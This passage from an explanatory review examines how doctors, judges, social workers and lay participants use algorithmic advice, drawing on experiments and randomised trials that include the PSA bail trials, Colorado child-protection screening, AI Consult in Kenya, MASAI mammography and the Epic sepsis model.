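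In both columns, a doctor who can't tell which answer is right should side with the program when they disagree. If she always keeps her own answer, she is right 70 times out of 100 instead of 80. If the mistakes are independent and she sides with the program in a random half of the disagreements, she is right 75 times. So a doctor can be right to trust the answers she and the program agree on, and still lose accuracy by keeping her own when they differ. An experiment can show that she is biased only if researchers know how accurate she and the program are, and how often their mistakes coincide.

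In their later paper, Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that people making numerical estimates should generally give advice about half the weight, provided it is well intended and independent of their own estimate. The pathologists came close to this rough standard, with an average reliance of 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice. The advice was wrong in many of these cases, but the pathologists could not have known that just from how far it was from their own estimates.

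### Physicians and a label that the evidence contradicted

In the experiments described so far, people formed an opinion before they saw the AI's advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, reversed the order. Physicians first saw an AI system's classification of each fictitious patient as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The classification was wrong, because the treatment had the same effect in both groups. The physicians then gave the treatment and saw what happened to each patient, so they had the information to discover the error.

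The 223 physicians kept rating the classification as reliable, even though their own patients' recoveries contradicted it. In the first experiment, the treatment was moderately effective for all patients. In the second it was ineffective, which the physicians also failed to notice.

The physicians knew nothing about the patients' sensitivity until the AI told them, so they could not have been defending their own diagnoses. Their initial belief in the label fits automation bias, although they might have believed a colleague just as readily. Their failure to learn from the recoveries looks more like confirmation bias, which can preserve a belief whatever its source. A doctor who expects "sensitive" patients to recover may remember those who do and attribute the other outcomes to bad luck. Researchers could test whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI by giving a control group the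 same labels from a human specialist. They could also measure how much the labels impeded learning by comparing the physicians with others who treated the same patients without labels.

Learning from a series of patients is harder than checking a gauge, as Skitka's students could. If doctors each treat ten patients labelled sensitive and ten labelled insensitive, and every patient has an even chance of recovery, about one doctor in four will see at least two more recoveries in the "sensitive" group by luck alone. Those doctors' own experience will seem to confirm a worthless label. An ineffective treatment is even harder to detect. If half of the patients would have recovered anyway, a doctor who treats everyone sees half of them get better and has no untreated patients to compare them with.

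The label can also affect which evidence a doctor collects. If she gives the drug only to patients labelled sensitive, she won't find out that the others respond equally well. The courts have the same selective labels problem, but here the doctor's belief in the algorithm keeps her from seeing the outcomes that would correct that belief.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

When a prior belief concerns a whole group of people, following advice selectively can become discrimination. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

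In the first experiment, members of the public did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias. This result is narrow because the Dutch test would not detect participants who trusted both sources too much. Skitka's measure would detect them, because she counted a commission error whenever someone followed an aid against better evidence, whether or not they would also have followed a person.

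The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference. So the algorithm neither created nor removed the prejudice in this experiment, although governments often adopt algorithms partly to make decisions more neutral.

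The third experiment repeated the design with civil servants, who showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants might also differ from the public for other reasons, such as training or a wish to give a researcher the proper answer. The evidence for selective adherence in this work therefore comes mainly from one experiment with citizens.

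### Risk scores for defendants

In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how online workers with no legal training used risk scores. Participants read short profiles of criminal defendants and predicted how likely each was to miss a court date or be rearrested if released before trial. Only some participants saw a risk score. Those who did predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor at judging how accurate they or the score had been.

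They also used the scores differently for black and white defendants. Seeing a score led them to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Green and Chen called such patterns "disparate interactions". An audit of the algorithm could miss them because they arise in *h*, the human step between prediction and decision.

Green and Chen then tested whether seeing a score changes people's goals. In an experiment published in 2021, they had 2,140 lay participants make simulated decisions about pretrial detention or government loans. In the pretrial cases, seeing the score made participants respond more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan cases, it made them more averse to risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3 per cent. These shifts worked against the benefit of more accurate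 predictions.

Neither confirmation bias nor automation bias explains this second result well. Seeing a score may have drawn participants' attention to risk and away from the harm of detention or the purpose of a loan, even if they did not believe the score too much or prefer scores that matched their views. In the model of judges described earlier, this shift in attention would lower the level of risk at which a person chooses jail, even when she fears no blame and understands the score perfectly.

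Online workers have no experience of sentencing, so judges may behave differently. In 2020 Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges a written case and asked for a sentence. They varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent, and whether the case included a risk assessment. The risk assessment made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant but more likely to imprison the poor one.

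The same information thus pushed the two sentences in opposite directions. Some judges may have interpreted it through a stereotype about poor people and crime, which would make this selective adherence. But a judge may also see poverty as a reason for leniency when thinking about blame and as a sign of risk when thinking about future crime. An assessment that shifted the judge's attention from blame to risk could then lead the judge to treat poverty as a reason for a harsher sentence. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the judges sentenced an invented defendant and did not first record their own estimate of risk.

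### Lay people and experts

A common objection to this field is that automation bias may occur mainly when paid volunteers do unfamiliar tasks, in which case we may learn little about doctors and judges from these experiments. Green and Chen's participants illustrate the problem. An online worker who earns a small fee for predicting rearrests has little knowledge of her own to weigh against a score, and she may have little reason to think about it for long.

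Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed 37 experiments in which people used AI systems, many of them with explanations, to analyse data or make decisions. Some researchers reported that people followed AI recommendations over their own judgement, while others found little or no sign of this. Ziadeh and Knoche blame the contradiction on poor descriptions of the tasks, experiments without a realistic context and too little testing with the people who would use the systems. They want researchers to report how much participants know about the subject, about data analysis and about AI, since someone may be an expert in one and a novice in another.

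Ziadeh and Knoche's review does not show that expertise solves the problem. Even when the participants were experts accepting or rejecting a single suggestion from the system, researchers disagreed about whether automation bias occurred. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that when a system overloads people with information, some defer to it and others stop using it, but nobody yet knows why people respond differently.

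Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors working outside their specialty. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* describes a pilot study in which 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was right, correct diagnoses rose by 13.2 percentage points in everyday cases and by 16.5 in another set. When it was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct treatment plans by 29. Because the doctors had already given their own answers, this drop measures the effect of the wrong advice, apart from any changes they would have made on reconsidering. Their confidence also rose slightly after the wrong advice, by 5.7 points.

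Many of these doctors abandoned correct diagnoses, which fits automation bias or ordinary deference to advice. Confirmation bias alone would have led them to keep those diagnoses. They were medical experts, but general practitioners see far fewer skin cancers than dermatologists do and may reasonably doubt their own judgment. The psychologists and pathologists, who held more firmly to their own views, were doing something closer to their usual work. Familiarity with the particular task may therefore matter more than professional status. If a hospital gives the same program to specialists and generalists, the specialists could ignore its good advice and the generalists could follow its mistakes.

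## Randomised trials in working courts, agencies and clinics

Researchers who use written cases know the right answers, but those who study working courts face the selective labels problem. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. Social workers face the same problem, because they rarely learn what would have happened to a family if they had made the other choice.

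Past records are a poor test of a risk score because they show who missed court only among the defendants a judge released. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants. A researcher can check the score against those 700, but not against the 300 the judge jailed. Those 300 worried the judge most, often for reasons the score leaves out, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Past records are also a poor test of judges, since a judge who jailed everybody would have no missed court dates and no visible mistakes.

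### What random assignment can show

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by randomly choosing which cases come with a score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, count two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then misbehaves, and requiring bail from someone who would have behaved if released.

Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without a score. They release 750 defendants, 200 of whom don't come to court, and require cash bail from the other 250. In another 1,000 cases they see a score and again release 750, but only 180 don't come to court, so the judges have made 20 fewer mistaken releases.

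Let *N* be the number of defendants per 1,000 who would come to court if released. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in cases with and without the score. Judges needlessly required bail from *N* − 550 people without the score and *N* − 570 with it, a difference of about 20 whatever *N* is. Including the other mistakes it prevented, the score prevented about 40 mistakes per 1,000 cases, although the total number the judges made is unknown.

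This reasoning works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. Defendants who learn that they were scored as dangerous might behave differently, so researchers should not tell them whether the judge saw a score. The method also evaluates every decision by what would happen if the defendant were released, so it does not address whether bail would change anything, which is what the triage score is meant to estimate.

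### The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system that dozens of American jurisdictions give judges deciding whether to release someone after an arrest. It scores the defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for the PSA's development and has helped fund the trials described here.

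*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) lists the points given for each risk factor. For example, a 22-year-old arrested for a non-violent offence might have another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour, and one missed court date in the past two years. For the risk of a new crime, he would get 3 points for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction, 1 for the missed date and 2 for being 22 or younger. His total of 7 points converts to a score of 5. For the risk of missing court, he would get 4 points, which convert to a score of 4.

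A separate local rule, the Decision Making Framework, turns these scores into a recommendation. During the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, it recommended cash bail if either score was 5 or more, if the violence flag was on, or if the case involved certain serious violent charges or extradition. Otherwise it recommended a signature bond, where the defendant promises to return and pays nothing. It would recommend cash bail for the 22-year-old. A 23-year-old with the same record would have only 5 points for new crime, which converts to a score of 4, so it would recommend a signature bond for him.

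The PSA's scores estimate risk the same way everywhere, but the local rule that turns them into a recommendation also reflects how much risk a county will tolerate. A judge who departs from the recommendation may therefore accept the prediction and disagree with the county only about how much risk to tolerate.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the Dane County trial, which they believe was the first randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores with a real judge. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job, family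 and ties to the area. The analysis covers the first cases of 1,891 people, and the judge received the PSA printout in 948 of those cases.

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases without seeing it and 75.5 per cent after seeing it. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the printout, but from somewhat different people. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 43 per cent of cases without the printout and 52 per cent with it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge required cash bail in 15 per cent of cases without the printout and 11 per cent with it.

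These changes did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. The counts for new crimes show why.

| | 943 cases without the PSA | 948 cases with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Mistaken releases fell by 1.1 points. The share of people who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble rose by 0.7 points, so needless bail fell by the same amount. Total mistakes therefore fell by nearly two points. But by the same calculation, mistakes rose by nearly one point for missed court dates and by two points for violent crime. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, chance alone could move any of these results by roughly five to seven points. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in their own analysis. The trial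 is good evidence against a large benefit, but it could easily have missed a small one.

No group of defendants had their cases decided by the PSA alone, but researchers can still compare its recommendations with the judge's decisions where the two disagreed. In the group without the printout, the judge gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and required cash bail from 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond. Of all the people in that group who got a signature bond, only 36 went on to commit a new violent crime, so the judge was right about at least 159 of the 195. Even if the PSA was right about the other 36 and all 89 who had to pay bail, it was right in only 125 of the disagreements, against the judge's 159.

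Ben-Michael and colleagues refined this argument and found that the PSA alone would have made significantly more mistakes about both missed court dates and violent crime than the judge did, with or without the printout. It tended to produce more false positives, meaning needless bail. A large language model they tested in place of the judge also did worse.

The comparison on violent crime puts the PSA at a disadvantage, because its recommendation also accounts for missed court dates and non-violent crime. Counting both kinds of mistake equally also affects the result. A county that considered a new crime far worse than a needless demand for bail might prefer the harsher recommendations. Imai and colleagues concluded from the Dane County data that the recommendations may be too severe unless a county gives enough weight to preventing new crimes and missed court dates.

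Both analyses used interim data. The court assigned cases for 30 months, but the 2020 paper covers only the first 12, with a year of follow-up. The 2024 paper uses a slightly updated version of the same data. Only one judge took part. The judge saw the PSA in half the cases and may have learned what it tended to recommend, then applied the same logic in the other half, which would have made the printout's effect look smaller. The PSA may also have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, but the researchers present this evidence as only suggestive.

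### Judges who were harsher than the tool

In a later trial in four Utah counties, Imai and colleagues found that judges disagreed with the PSA in the opposite direction. The judges used only files to make the first decision about release, without a hearing where the defendant or a lawyer could speak. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever they found in an online search of criminal records and, in randomly chosen cases, the PSA. Defendants stayed in the same group if police arrested them again, but the analysis used only first arrests. The dataset has 9,855 cases.

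The table compares the two trials. "Release" means release without cash bail, and every figure is a share of all the cases in its column. The Utah figures in the last row are what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total.

| | Dane, without PSA | Dane, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA and judge both for release | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
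| PSA against release, judge for it | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| PSA for release, judge against it | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA and judge both against release | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |

In Utah, judges refused release against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7 per cent of all cases when they couldn't see it and 46.1 per cent when they could. The PSA recommended release for only about two-thirds of defendants. Among them, judges refused release to about 80 per cent when they couldn't see the recommendation and 72 per cent when they could.

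That is under-reliance if the judges should have followed the advice, and the results suggest that they often should have. Judges released about 18 per cent of defendants without the PSA and 24 per cent with it. If the extra releases had been dangerous, rearrests should have risen noticeably. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that about 16 per cent of defendants were rearrested within two years without the PSA and 17 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because Imai and colleagues assigned the PSA at random, this comparison avoids the selective labels problem. It suggests that judges without the PSA required bail from many people who would not have been rearrested if released without bail.

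The comparison doesn't show that all the remaining overrides were mistakes. About 15 per cent of the defendants whom judges kept on bail or in jail against the PSA's advice were rearrested within two years, but nobody knows how many would have been rearrested if the judges had released them. Some judges may have thought that even a small risk justified bail. If so, they disagreed with the local rule rather than the prediction, and a more accurate score would not have changed their minds.

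Judges in Utah may have been harsher because the only account they read came from the police. Fear of blame, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, may also have contributed, since a crime by someone a judge released attracts more attention than a needless night in jail. The trial can't separate these explanations. Together, the two trials show that a tool's effect depends on what judges were doing before they had it. Agreement with the PSA rose by about six points in both places, but this left the amount of bail almost unchanged in Dane County and led to more releases in Utah.

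### Screening reports of child abuse

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) found signs of a benefit in child protection. Their trial took place in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams have only minutes for each family and investigate about 30 per cent of reports.

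The teams could consult an algorithm that scored each child from 1 to 20. The score estimated the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. This ranged from less than half a per cent for a score of 1 to 48 per cent for a score of 20. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, almost all of which the workers could already look up, and did not take the new allegation into account. Agencies elsewhere, including in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used similar tools.

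The algorithm predicted removal from home, while the workers had to decide whom to visit, and this mismatch could lead to deployment bias. But the workers knew what the algorithm predicted, and the training before the trial warned them not to decide by the score alone. They learned, for example, that state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and the score is low. They also learned that the team should not investigate a new report that did not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines it, even if the child had a long history and a high score.

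The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills randomised households, and each family stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Using the score was voluntary, but the teams recorded it in at least 73 per cent of the discussions where they could see it. The researchers looked up the children's later hospital visits anywhere in the state, so their main results didn't depend on the agency's judgement of which children had been harmed.

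Children whose teams could see the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries (p = 0.068), or about 34 fewer per 1,000 children, compared with 166 per 1,000 in the control group. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). In an earlier draft, from January 2025, Grimon and Mills estimated a larger fall in injury visits, of 29 per cent.

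The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. All six kinds of visit fell, though none of the falls was significant on its own at the 5 per cent level. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. When the score was temporarily unavailable to workers who should have seen it, the children did about as well as the control group, which makes it more likely that seeing the score caused the improvement. Two researchers who work on such tools, one of whom developed this one, led the wider research programme that included the trial, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

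The teams did not investigate more families or simply shift their investigations towards children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising the family's history, which left workers more time to think about the new allegation. Notes from the meetings support this, as teams with the score seem to have paid more attention to things it left out, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since the last report. The gains were largest in complex cases, including those where workers said they were unsure.

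A high score also doesn't mean that another visit will help. Social workers had investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, and many had an open case. The teams may have considered how much a new visit would change, which a triage score is meant to measure, while the algorithm estimated only risk. Grimon and Mills's simulations suggest that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The simulations rest on assumptions, however, because the trial had no group of families for whom the algorithm made the decisions.

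In this trial, the score may have reduced investigations of Black families, although many people worry that such tools will increase them. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk much more often than other children with similar scores, but with it they investigated the two groups at similar rates. The size of the change is very uncertain because the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

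### A language model that checks notes in Kenya

In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often without a doctor to consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a program called AI Consult in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. As a clinical officer typed notes, the language model GPT-4o checked them in the background and displayed a green signal if it found no problem, yellow if it generated advice, and red if it found something potentially dangerous.

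WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports one officer's account of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and sent him to a specialist, who diagnosed a heart defect. The alert prevented what might have been a serious mistake, but a single case can't show how often this happens or how often an alert sends a healthy child for tests.

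Agweyu and colleagues randomly gave the program to 52 clinical officers and left 51 without it. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 patients who joined the study. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the program and 2.0 per cent of those whose officers didn't. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the program, but the result was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

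The raw figures slightly favour the control group while the adjusted ones favour the program, possibly because the two groups of officers were distributed differently across the clinics. In the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw officers with the program and only 24 saw officers without it, while in the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients were sicker at some clinics than at others, a simple comparison would partly reflect differences between the clinics. The adjustment is reasonable, but the "23 per cent decrease" reported by WEMU can give the false impression that fewer patients in the AI group did badly.

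A panel of Kenyan doctors also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74 per cent higher with the program, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 per cent higher. But the program worked by criticising officers' notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. The trial found no clear difference in several things that are easier to check, such as whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or detected malnutrition.

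The trial may also have failed to show a benefit because most patients in primary care recover whatever happens. Only about 2 per cent of cases ended in failure, so even a useful program had few failures to prevent. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

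The officers often did not follow the program's advice in full. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92 per cent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice completely in only 19.5 per cent of these cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4 per cent of cases. This points to under-reliance, although one might have expected over-reliance from busy officers with less training than doctors. About 4 per cent of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, so following every alert would have caused some harm too.

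How a clinic introduces the program may affect how people use it. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same network of clinics, Robert Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. They said these results depended on fitting the program into clinicians' normal work and actively encouraging them to use it. In the randomised trial, the officers got no extra incentive to follow the advice.

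### Swedish mammography and the test of a whole procedure

The Kenyan trial added a program to an otherwise unchanged consultation, while the Swedish MASAI trial, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, changed the screening procedure itself. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the trial, an AI system gave each woman's mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images, but radiologists still decided whom to call back for more tests.

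More than 105,000 women took part. In 2025, Lång's team reported that radiologists using the new procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. They made 44 per cent fewer readings, and false positives hardly rose, from 1.4 to 1.5 per cent of women. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the team also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, often because the screening missed them. In 2026 the team reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This showed that the new procedure was not meaningfully worse, though not that it was better.

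A radiologist who sees a low AI score may look less carefully, and under the new procedure most low-scoring mammograms had no second reader to catch her mistakes. The experiments with planted errors suggest this danger is real. MASAI didn't measure automation bias separately, but any cancers radiologists missed because of it count against the new procedure. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the procedure needs to know that net effect more than how often radiologists defer to a wrong score.

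The result applies to the whole procedure, not to the AI system alone. Suppose another hospital buys the same system but has only one radiologist read each mammogram, including those with a score of 10. It would save even more time, but the women most likely to have cancer would lose their second reader. The trial provides no evidence that this would be safe. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the marks on the images and how much from concentrating second readings on high-risk women, which researchers would have to test separately.

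The other trials also differ in how much of the procedure the researchers tested.

| Trial | What changed | What people had to do with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Judge received a printout | Nothing; the judge could ignore it |
| Utah | Judges received the PSA with the file | Nothing; judges could ignore it |
| Colorado child protection | Teams could look up a score during the meeting, after training on its limits | Use was voluntary, but managers encouraged it |
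| Kenya | Program checked notes automatically | Officers could reject the advice |
| MASAI | AI score decided how many radiologists read each mammogram | Follow a set rule for one or two readings |

The two trials with the most encouraging results, in Colorado and Sweden, gave people more guidance on what the AI was for. But we can't conclude from five trials that the guidance made the difference, because the trials also differed in the accuracy of the tools, the difficulty of the decisions and the ease of measuring success. A radiologist can confirm a cancer with a biopsy within weeks, but a judge can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done. To test the effect of guidance, a county could give all its judges the PSA and train a randomly chosen group of them on what it leaves out, similar to the training that social workers received in Colorado.

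## Clinical systems observed in everyday use

Hospitals usually install software without a randomised trial, so most evidence about its long-term effects comes from ordinary patient records. Unlike an experiment that lasts an afternoon, these records cover real patients, the mistakes the program actually makes, and doctors who have used it long enough to form habits.

Without random assignment, it is hard to tell what caused a change. A clinic that finds more cancers after buying a program may also have hired a better radiologist or begun inviting older women for screening. Comparing it with clinics that didn't buy the program has a similar problem, because clinics that can afford new software may differ in other ways. Researchers can adjust only for recorded differences.

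### Computer-aided detection in mammography

American regulators approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) program for mammograms in 1998. A radiologist is supposed to read the mammogram herself, then look at the spots the program marked in case she missed something. Much of the early evidence came from reader studies, in which radiologists read a stored set of mammograms with far more cancers than they would normally see.

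In one such study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 women's mammograms with and without CAD. Thirty-one of the women had interval cancers. With CAD, the radiologists caught the cancer in 42.1 per cent of readings, up from 32.2 per cent. They also recalled healthy women for more tests in 23.9 per cent of readings, up from 16.9 per cent.

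CAD therefore led to 58 more detections and 118 more false alarms, or about two false alarms for each extra cancer found. But a quarter of the women in the study had cancer, compared with roughly five in 1,000 at an ordinary screening. If the same percentages applied to 2,000 women at an ordinary screening, CAD would find about one extra cancer and cause about 140 extra false alarms. The real percentages would differ because radiologists had already missed the study's cancers once, but false alarms matter much more when nearly everyone is healthy.

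In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared American clinics that had adopted CAD with clinics that had not, and found that CAD increased recalls. They also measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer is rated more suspicious than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect reader 1. According to Roy and colleagues, Fenton's figures were 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues found no gain from CAD in another large set of American records.

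Neither study was randomised, and other research was more favourable to CAD. The review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* describes conflicting results and cites an earlier review in which most studies found that a single radiologist caught more cancers with CAD but also recalled more women. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argued that CAD would become increasingly important if designers paid more attention to some of its problems.

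The reader study suggests two reasons why CAD might disappoint in practice. The program marked at least one spot on 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases, so a radiologist who used it every day would soon learn that most marks were false alarms. It also failed to mark the cancer in 15 of the 31 women who had it. A radiologist reassured by the absence of a mark might make an omission error, missing a cancer she would have found alone.

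Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues in Britain found that readers were more likely to miss a cancer when computer-aided detection (CAD) had failed to mark it than when they read the same mammogram without CAD. Such errors may explain why CAD helped the weakest readers but hurt the best ones in the study by Povyakalo and colleagues. The best readers could find subtle cancers that the program missed, while weaker readers would have overlooked them anyway. These tests used stored mammograms, but they suggest how a program could find some extra cancers and still bring no overall gain in a clinic.

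Newer AI systems learn from large collections of mammograms and can mark spots and score how suspicious an image is. Park, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*, ran one on earlier mammograms from 204 women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. It had a sensitivity of 67.2 per cent (the share of cancers it flagged) and a specificity of 91.2 per cent (the share of cancer-free results it correctly cleared). That specificity implies far fewer false alarms than the older program produced, though the two studies used different images.

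Clinics can also use the score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram, as in the MASAI trial. The disappointing results with CAD therefore don't show that newer systems will fail. But a radiologist has more reason to trust a better program when it finds nothing, so she may be less likely to catch the cancers it misses.

### What the Epic sepsis model learned to predict

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic records software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that recalculates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hospitals can set it to alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

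According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic trained the model using cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals would most like warnings about patients whose sepsis their doctors have not noticed, but Karandeep Singh, who led an evaluation at Michigan, pointed out that the model was therefore learning to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

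This is measurement bias in Suresh and Guttag's sense, because billed and treated sepsis served as a proxy for sepsis itself. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who had already started treatment could raise the score. She might then take the alert as confirmation of her diagnosis, even though it partly reflected her own prescription.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, using a definition of sepsis closer to the ones federal health agencies use. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays but identified only 33 per cent of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12 per cent had sepsis.

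The alerts also tended to miss the patients who most needed them. Of the 843 cases the model caught, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, about 60 per cent of the cases it missed did receive them in time. These figures imply that treatment was not timely in about 22 per cent of the cases the model caught and about 40 per cent of those it missed.

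| Sepsis cases | Model raised an alert | Model did not | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely antibiotics | 660 | about 1,025 | 39% |
| No timely antibiotics | 183 | about 684 | 21% |

The model flagged cases that doctors treated in time at nearly twice the rate of those they did not treat in time. Some cases are obvious, so this would probably happen to some extent with any model. But it means the overall figure of 33 per cent overstates how much the alerts could add to what doctors already knew. The hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one who had sepsis and was not getting timely antibiotics.

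Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said Michigan's threshold was relatively low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to catch more possible cases, while a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms. Epic also denied that the formula was secret, saying customers could see it.

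A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but caught less than a third of the sepsis cases. It could not have improved the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. Tuning the model to local patients is a better answer, because results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the first version from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

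### Too many alerts

If only 12 per cent of flagged patients have sepsis, staff have to check about eight to find one case. A nurse who has just checked seven patients without sepsis will expect the eighth alert to be false, and she will usually be right. Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many alerts that they stop responding properly. It is a form of under-reliance, because they dismiss correct warnings along with false ones. If staff at Michigan had ignored half the alerts at random, the share of sepsis cases the alerts helped them catch would have fallen from 33 to about 16 per cent.

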